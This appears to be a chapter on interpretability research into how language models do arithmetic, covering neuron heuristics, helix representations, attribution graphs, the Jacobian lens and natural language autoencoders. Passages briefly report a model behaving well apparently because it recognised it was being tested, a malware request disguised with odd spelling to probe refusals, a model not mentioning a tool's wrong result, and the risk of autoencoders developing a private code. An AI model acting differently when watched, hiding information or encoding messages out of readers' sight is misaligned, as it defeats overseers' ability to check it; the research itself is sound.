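Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic without training a replacement. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they worked directly with neurons, the units of the feed-forward blocks. They studied four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

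The researchers first replaced the activation of each attention head and feed-forward block with its activation from a different problem to see which ones affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carried information about the numbers and the operation to the final position, where feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers produced the answer. To test these components, called a circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all other components with their averages. The circuit scored 0.96 for how strongly it favoured the correct answer, on a scale where 0 is the score with the whole network replaced and 1 is the score with it intact.

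Each operation needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the middle and late layers. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range, including 158, the answer to 226 − 68. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder when divided by a given number. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that most activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covered. By this test, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

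Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it covered from about 95% to 66% on average, and reduced accuracy less on other prompts. The model still answered many of the covered prompts correctly because several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons from many of the rules relevant to a particular prompt reduced accuracy much further.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models it studied use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules that together favour the right answer. Saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training showed that these rules developed gradually and were already the main source of accuracy early on, with no sign of an earlier method that they later replaced. By contrast, the small network that learned addition modulo 113 moved from memorised answers to a formula.

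Nikankin and colleagues also examined why Llama3-8B sometimes gets sums wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of relevant rules. But on the prompts it got wrong, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. The researchers chose the rule categories themselves after looking at the neurons, so they may have imposed some order that the model does not use.

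### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began by examining how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly.

In all three models, a number's activation combined a straight line, which tracks the number's size, with four circles. The circles have periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a number's position on each one repeats after that many steps. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, and the researchers call the four-circle version a helix too. The four-circle version represents a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each period T.

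A model could add two numbers by adding their positions on each circle, as in the clock method that small networks use for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the positions would be:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Total | Position of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5, which wraps to 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15, which wraps to 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

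The circle with period 10 gives the last digit. The circle with period 100 gives the whole answer, but reading it requires much greater precision because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and then patched in the activation for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Patching in only the part the helix describes raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Using a standard statistical summary instead raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect, so the result does not come merely from fitting a flexible curve.

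The researchers then followed the helix through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the final position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into scores for possible answers. Just 1% of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs to those neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

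Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that certain blocks receive helices for a and b and produce one for a + b, but they could not isolate how the blocks do this, which is the most important step in the account. They suspect that the blocks use the trigonometric identities from the clock method. The pizza method found in small networks is another way to combine circles, so their findings are good evidence for a variable explanation but weaker evidence for an algorithm explanation.

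### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues say that models don't rely on a single algorithm to add, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they use the clock algorithm. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so at least one must be partly wrong about those models. But much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so a wave with period 10 describes it well.

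Ameisen and colleagues found features for rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that resemble both the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues described and coarse and fine versions of the clock. But the features build on one another in stages, so calling them a "bag" of heuristics understates how organised they are. The helix also does not account for some important features, such as those for numbers that begin with particular digits.

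Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form one procedure that works the same way for every sum. If they do, someone should be able to find the operation that combines the two helices. If the model relies on separate rules, its errors should occur where those rules give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues found a slight tendency of this kind, but a clock with imprecise angles would also make mistakes, so this tendency doesn't settle the question. The percentages don't settle it either, because the 96% for the circuit shows that the researchers found nearly all the components that matter, and the 75% for the helix shows how well a formula can stand in for some of their inputs.

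### Where in the network the answer appears

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied when a model forms its answer. They used early decoding, which applies the model's final scoring step to activations from an earlier layer to show what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The next section covers newer methods for reading activations, including the Jacobian lens.

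In GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, number tokens became noticeably more likely around layer 9. For sums below 100, the correct answer appeared as early as layer 26 and was usually the top prediction by layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, it appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only at the end. Attention mostly brought in the numbers and the plus sign, while the feed-forward blocks produced the result. GPT-2 XL, which is bad at arithmetic, did not show this split between attention and feed-forward blocks.

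Early decoding can miss an answer that the model holds in a form its final step cannot decode. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on Llama3-8B and could extract the correct answer with high accuracy from layer 16 of 32, which is much earlier relative to the model's depth, though the comparison is loose because the models differ. Baeumel and colleagues also saw signs of this limit. In most cases, at most one of the two numbers being added ever appeared as a top prediction at the final position, although the model needs both.

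### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

The graphs miss some of the computation because it is in the corrections that make the replacement match the original. These corrections appear as nodes with no explanation and nothing leading into them. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. In one case, the researchers disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were corrections, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused. This problem is especially likely with text unlike the transcoder's training data, which might include a research proof in unusual notation.

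A more basic gap is that the method doesn't explain attention. It fixes the attention weights, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because a feature marked option B as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention weights through pairs of interacting features and add these explanations to the graphs.

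The features depend on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found only narrower features, each active on some of the prompts. Larger dictionaries split concepts into even narrower features, so the size of the dictionary partly determines which steps appear in a graph. People then regroup the features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information.

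Labels can also be wrong. The researchers initially relied on examples of text and labeled the feature for 6 plus 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They discovered the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 two-digit sums, a complete check that few other subjects allow.

Finally, the replacement can match the original's activations and still work differently. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Interventions can catch some of these mismatches, but the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. Even if a graph passes its tests, other explanations may pass them too, as with the small XOR networks.

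### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Problems like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, to stop pursuing complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the change in December 2025. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judges its methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks. Nanda (2025) explained the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His explanation carries some weight because he had led the work that decoded addition modulo 113.

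The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into sparse features much as transcoders do for feed-forward blocks. It measured progress by how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct an activation, but did not know how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the researchers had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly did not. The team still considers the features good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but when researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends building a dataset to study that directly.

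The announcement gives other reasons to doubt that complete reverse-engineering is close. Reconstruction error shows no sign of disappearing. Interventions are hard to interpret because networks partly compensate for them. Current models also write long chains of thought and use tools, so a full explanation would have to cover many passes through the network and what happens between them.

As an example of the new approach, the team cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. To suppress this recognition, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in activation space derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse features did no better than this simple method.

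That experiment shows that researchers can change a model's behaviour usefully without understanding most of it. But controlling a model's output does not reveal the steps it took to reach a theorem. The team accepts understanding as a goal, as long as it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. It calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not ask others to stop pursuing it. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental.

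### The case for reading neurons directly

The case for sparse dictionaries rests on the belief that individual neurons are too muddled to study. A network that represents more concepts than it has neurons may have to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. Early measurements seemed to support this. A 2023 Anthropic study scored how well people could interpret a small model's neurons, and the median score was 0 out of 14.

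Later results are more encouraging. In their 2026 conference paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than most of those in the arithmetic studies. The researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The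 researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

Cammarata's accompanying essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its original evidence. Cammarata estimates that in another model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks that many jobs that seem unrelated are one job that spread during training. For example, a neuron for the letter pair "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages come from preliminary checks and depend on the chosen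 thresholds.

These numbers are promising, but some of the tests are lenient, because it is easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated functions. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoders did substantially better on every measure, including interpretability, than neurons whose weak activations had been removed. That comparison may have been unfair to neurons, because it set every activation below a cutoff to zero, including strongly negative ones, which Tigges and colleagues found can also matter.

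If neurons were readable, researchers could study the model itself instead of an imperfect copy, which would remove one source of error. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Nikankin and colleagues could describe 91% of the neurons important to each operation, yet researchers still disagree about whether the same models add by following an algorithm.

### Beyond sums

The arithmetic results weaken as the problems become more varied. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so an explanation of addition covers only part of what a model does for multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on a very simple algebra problem, solving x − a = 0 for x. The helix had 68% of the effect of the full activation, compared with 86% for addition, and did slightly worse than the standard statistical summary.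 The model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Haiku handles a two-step calculation, (4 + 5) × 3, which it correctly answers as 27. They found that the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9" but also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour using 9 as an intermediate result. This partly explains how the model avoids stopping too early. Baeumel and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX-20B sums and differences of three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48, and it got at most 12% right. In 62% of cases, no more than one of the three numbers ever appeared as a top prediction at the final position, which may be why it failed.

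Pan and colleagues describe a study of a task closer to mathematical proof. The researchers trained a small transformer to find paths through tree diagrams and found that it worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer. When a path was too long for the number of layers, the model used special positions in the text to work on other parts of the path in parallel, along with a rule that looked one step ahead. People often search for proofs backwards in a similar way, but this model had only one task, with a fixed set of possible moves.

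More researchers can now attempt this work. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have rebuilt the attribution graph method, and participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released a free library that works on small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Some researchers use the graphs to detect wrong reasoning steps without trying to explain the whole solution.

A long proof is harder to trace than a sum because each attribution graph explains only one token. A proof of 5,000 tokens would need up to 5,000 graphs, and someone would have to work out which tokens contained the important decisions. Many of those decisions would depend on earlier lines, which the model accesses through attention, and the original graphs don't explain attention.

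## Reading intermediate results from a model's activations

An attribution graph traces how features influence one another, which takes a lot of work for every token. Finding out only what a model represents at a given layer and position takes less work. If a model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in steps, then 21 and 42 should be somewhere in its activations before it answers 49, even if it never writes them down. Researchers look for such intermediate results with a lens, a fixed calculation that turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens.

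### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The early decoding that Baeumel and colleagues used is better known as the logit lens, because researchers call the scores a model gives to tokens "logits". If W is the table that produces these scores, norm the rescaling just before it and softmax the conversion into probabilities, then for an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

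The logit lens works fairly well late in the network, but earlier layers may store the same concept along a different direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on a question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then give its colour. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier ones.

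An older fix, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. It predicts that output so well that its readings don't show the intermediate steps. On the Mars question, its top reading was "red" from layer 38 onwards. All layer numbers for Claude in this section run from 0 at the start of the network to 100 at the end.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in July 2026, measures the effect of an activation on what the model goes on to say. Suppose someone slightly changes one number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table that records how much each final number changes for a small change in each earlier number. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 passages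 of text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all passages

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that a large first number in the last layer made the model output "21". At some middle layer, the model stores its 21 in the second number, and later layers move it to the first. If the middle activation h is (0, 3), the logit lens misses the 21 because it scores "21" using only the first number, which is 0. The Jacobian J_ℓ includes the second number's effect on the first number in the last layer, so J_ℓ h is (3, 0), and "21" gets a high score.

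The averaging separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in a particular passage. If a passage asks for double some number, an activation for 21 makes the model more likely to say "42". Over many passages, such uses mostly cancel out, leaving a general tendency to say "21".

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a review invited by Anthropic, Neel Nanda explains why the Jacobian lens includes later positions in its average. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it recalls basketball at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the word right after it. A lens that considers only the next word can easily miss this. In the researchers' tests, versions of the Jacobian lens limited to a single position did only slightly better than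 the logit lens.

Nanda also explains why the Jacobian lens doesn't show results before the model has computed them, as the tuned lens can. The tuned lens in effect predicts what the model will have computed by the end. A Jacobian describes the effect of a tiny change, too small to trigger the further processing that a full-strength representation of basketball would.

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network and start to make sense around layer 38. From about layer 92, they mainly show the next token. Between those two layers, about 25 of these directions are active at a typical position. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, so the lens misses most of what the model represents.

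The researchers tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate results. The Jacobian lens found more of these results than the other two on every set, and far more than the logit lens on problems about the order of operations. It was already ahead when the researchers averaged over only ten passages, so building one takes little enough compute for outsiders to do it.

### Following a calculation through the layers

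In the clearest mathematical example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answered with 49, and applied the lens at the last token. The results of the three steps, 21, 42 and 49, did not appear in the readings from the first third of the network, then rose in the rankings together. They separated around layer 71, in the order the calculation requires.

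| Result | Step | Reaches the top of the lens reading | Patching it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 + 17 | around layer 71 | around layer 71 |
| 42 | 21 × 2 | about 8 layers later | around layer 79 |
| 49 | 42 + 7 | in the final layers | in the last few layers |

The last column comes from a check that did not use the lens. The researchers averaged the model's activations over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, and again over prompts in which it was another number, such as 30. They then added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at one layer. If the model uses the 21 at that layer, changing it to 30 should push the answer towards 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. This worked around layer 71, but not earlier or later. Changing the 42 to 30 should instead give 30 + 7 = 37, and this kind of change worked around layer 79.

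The match between the two methods is good evidence that the model computes these numbers in sequence and that the lens finds them where the model uses them. In a review, Nanda considers the patching check important because a fault in the lens could not have produced its result. The boundaries may be less sharp than they look because the researchers sampled only 25 layers, so a gap of eight on their scale is about two samples.

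A model can also do a calculation while writing unrelated text. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", then the rest of the word at successively later layers. Nothing in the copied sentence revealed the calculation. When the model also had to keep a topic such as citrus fruit in mind, the answer appeared near the top of the readings in 72% of trials, down from 95% without the extra topic.

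The researchers then built an attribution graph for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Sonnet 4.5, using lens directions as the nodes. The node for 42 received input from the node for 21 and from one labelled "doubled". The model had apparently merged "times" and "2" into a single operation. When the researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the answer changed to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

They also put 63 in two different places. When it replaced the 42, the model favoured 70 (63 + 7). When it replaced the 21, the model favoured 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Later parts of the network therefore use each intermediate result differently, and inserting 63 does not simply push the model to answer 63.

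This comes closer to explaining the algorithm than a list of numbers does, but the graph shows only part of the procedure. Most of the influence on the answer came through activity that the lens could not identify. The lens showed almost nothing of the first addition. The 21 appeared already computed, and swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to add them in activity that the lens does not detect.

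### Swapping an unspoken step

The researchers tested more systematically whether models use what the lens shows. They wrote 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

They then exchanged "spider" for "ant" in the activations. Let V be a table holding the two lens directions, and c the amounts of each in the activation h. The change is:

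h′ = h + V(swapped c − c)

If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else in the activation. After this swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

Across all 50 questions, swapping in a randomly chosen concept from the same category made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Many of the failures probably occurred because the lens direction poorly matched the model's representation of the concept. This would explain why, in related tests, swaps tended to fail when the lens had barely detected the original concept.

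The direction for "spider" might partly contain "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

The researchers also tested whether the lens directions matter more than the rest of the activation. For each intermediate concept, they built a probe without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split the probe into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10–15% of the probe's variation, but swapping it redirected the answer on 61% of 90 questions,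 compared with 28% for swapping the remainder.

Even that 28% depended mostly on the lens directions. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held those directions at their original values, which prevented later layers from rebuilding the swapped concept there. The lens thus picks out a small part of the activation that has most of the effect on the model's answers to such questions. The questions were about facts, however, so the percentages may not carry over to mathematics.

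### Numbers the lens misses

A similar test worked poorly for numbers. The researchers chose four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, and wrote four kinds of prompt for each category, such as asking for a country's capital or continent. They then swapped one item for another, such as France for China, and checked whether the answer changed to match. The swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number of successful swaps across all categories from 76 to 101 out of 192.

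The lens directions for number words were only weakly active before the swap. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives two possible explanations. The model may compute with small whole numbers outside the part of the activation that the lens reads. Or it may use that part, but represent small numbers along directions that don't line up with their tokens.

The Sonnet 4.5 graph does not show which reading is right, but it makes it unlikely that swaps fail for all numbers. Swaps of 21 and 42, which the model had computed itself, changed the answer as expected, but swaps of the 4 and the 17 in the prompt did not. Swapping the 7 had a partial effect.

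An experiment on counting gives some evidence that models can use numbers the lens does not detect. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how long they are. Yet no number tokens appeared in the lens readings, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number tokens appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

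A number missing from the readings may still be in the model and affect what it does. This is a serious limit for checking calculations, because an error could occur in a step that the readings don't show. The researchers suspect that the lens is most likely to miss well-practised operations, but they cannot predict which tasks it will miss.

The basic lens is also limited by the model's vocabulary, because it can identify only concepts that have their own token. "Photosynthesis", for example, shows up as "phot". Many models split numbers into separate digits. Nanda thinks such a model would still have a direction for twenty-two, but the lens could not identify it. A mathematical idea with no established name would be even harder to recognise.

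The researchers tried to work around this problem with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that naturally led up to it. This lens recovered long words about as well as short ones, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes returned the final answer instead of an intermediate result.

A list of words also doesn't show how its items are related. A reading with "21", "42" and "doubled" suggests that the model doubled 21 to get 42, but the same three words could appear if it had reached 42 another way. In the Sonnet 4.5 example, supporting the doubling interpretation required the graph and the swaps.

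### Problems with and without written steps

The researchers also removed many lens directions at once to find out which abilities depend on them. At each position, across a band of layers, they deleted the ten most active directions. They kept the directions for any token among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still output the token it was about to produce.

The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The deletion hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. They attribute this to the model not having to hold a result internally once it has written it down. Results on other tasks fit this explanation. The deletion barely affected the model's ability to judge whether a review was positive, but accuracy on two-step factual questions fell to near zero under the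 heaviest deletion.

The result suggests that lens readings are most useful where a solution skips steps, since the model has to carry out those steps internally. It does not show that the model relied on every written step.

### Nanda's assessment and replication

Nanda found the evidence for some kind of internal working memory compelling. Nanda's review classes the Jacobian lens as a tool for variable explanations. The lens can show that a model holds 21 and then 42, but researchers can learn how the model computes these values only indirectly, by observing and changing them.

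Nanda also expects the lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, because it will miss some concepts, show others that play no part in the answer, and produce some word lists that people misread. An investigator might therefore use it early on to form hypotheses about what a model was doing, then test them by other means. Nanda thinks most interpretability methods are unreliable in this way, and values having several because researchers can check the results of one against another.

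Nanda and two collaborators tried to repeat the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, using a lens they built from 25 short passages. They reproduced several results, but in weaker form. Swapping lens directions had some effect on the model's reports, and telling the model to think about something made that thing appear in the readings moderately often. Tests on translation and misspelled words also worked.

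The arithmetic test failed, and so did one on planning rhymes. Nanda thinks the team may have made a mistake, or Qwen may be less capable than Claude. Until someone finds out why the tests failed, the best evidence that a lens can be used to follow a calculation comes from Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine.

The two-step factual questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suggests the questions were too easy. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might not need to identify France first. It could combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction to get Paris in one step. In Claude, the earlier effect of the intermediate swaps counts against this shortcut, but the Qwen results don't rule it out.

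The replication also found tokens that may mark a procedure the model has started to run, rather than a variable. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and some that mean "what does this mean" appeared in the readings when the model processed an ambiguous sentence. When the team suppressed these tokens, the model became worse at identifying puns and rhymes. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, since the tokens could also be a side effect of confusion.

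### Describing activations in sentences

A list of single words is a crude summary of an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which appeared two months before the Jacobian lens, describes a way to get whole paragraphs instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

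Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. If z is the description that the first model writes for activation h, and R(z) is what the second model rebuilds from it, the loss is:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

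Here h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance is 1 between activations and h̄, and 0.3 between activations and their reconstructions, the fraction explained is 0.7. It would be 0 for always guessing h̄ and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the second keeps only the earlier layers. An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained the pair on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the fraction explained to about 0.3 or 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the first model for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation more accurately. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

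In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool on a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had already worked out 491 before calling the tool, and later went back to that result. An attribution graph supported this account. It showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and that they influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did.

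The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description. They then rebuilt an activation from each of the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two to the model's residual stream at that point.

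When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. The researchers suggest that the plan may have its main effect at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost in the reconstruction. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one failed on Opus 4.6 but worked on the older Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

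The descriptions also contain invented details. The descriptions for the couplet quoted an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, the autoencoder named a historical source that the passage did not mention. The rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

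Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes. Claims about the general subject were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. This is a problem for mathematics, where an exact number or the direction of an inequality can decide whether an argument works.

### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

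The loss measures how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, not whether the description is true. A false sentence doesn't increase the loss if it has no effect on the second model's output, and it may even reduce it. For example, a description that names the wrong source on Korean history still indicates that the passage is about Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true claims harmed reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the subject and then unrelated false claims. The pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

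The two models could also develop a private code, using word choice to carry information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. However, a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a readable description. In some early experiments without the initial training on summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving.

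For mathematics, the most troubling possibility is that the first model does some of the reasoning itself. Suppose an activation contains 4, 17 and a plus sign, but the model under study has not yet added the numbers. The first model, a capable language model, could add them and write "the sum is 21". The second could still rebuild the activation, because the description indicates which sum was involved. Readers would then wrongly conclude that the model under study had already done the addition. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with powerful mappings, which could make a network with random weights appear to follow an algorithm.

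A score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and that part could be important. The difference between 21 and 22, for example, might barely affect the squared distance but change the final answer.

The descriptions can still be useful despite these problems, because their claims can be tested. One way is to edit a description and predict the effect. Another is to look for the same result with a different method, as the researchers did for the 491. Each claim needs its own test, even when the reconstruction score is high. Even a true description covers only what one activation contains, and the researchers acknowledge that their method gives no insight into the algorithms a model runs.

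This method also takes a lot of computation, because each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, so someone checking a long proof would have to choose which tokens to examine, as with attribution graphs.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning without words, which is called latent reasoning. The model feeds a list of numbers from each pass straight into the next, instead of choosing a token and reading it back. This leaves no chain of thought to read, so readouts of the activations become more important.

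Researchers have tried the logit lens on a small model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, that reasons in six vectors before answering. Its training method, CODI, teaches the model to solve problems both with written steps and with vectors, and trains its internal state just before the answer to be similar in both cases. On GSM8K, the model got 41.6% of problems right with vectors, 42.1% with written steps and 36.7% with neither.

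The test problems had three steps. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. The final answer did not appear, probably because the written solutions used in training left out the last step. Across 1,000 problems, the lens gave the intermediate results high probability even when the model's answer was wrong.

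The researchers then replaced these vectors with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy fell only when those problems had different intermediate results. When the researchers replaced the 16 at the fifth vector with another number, the model sometimes gave the answer that number implied, and did so much more often than when they used a random vector. The replacement did not always work, perhaps because the model could still calculate from the numbers in the problem.

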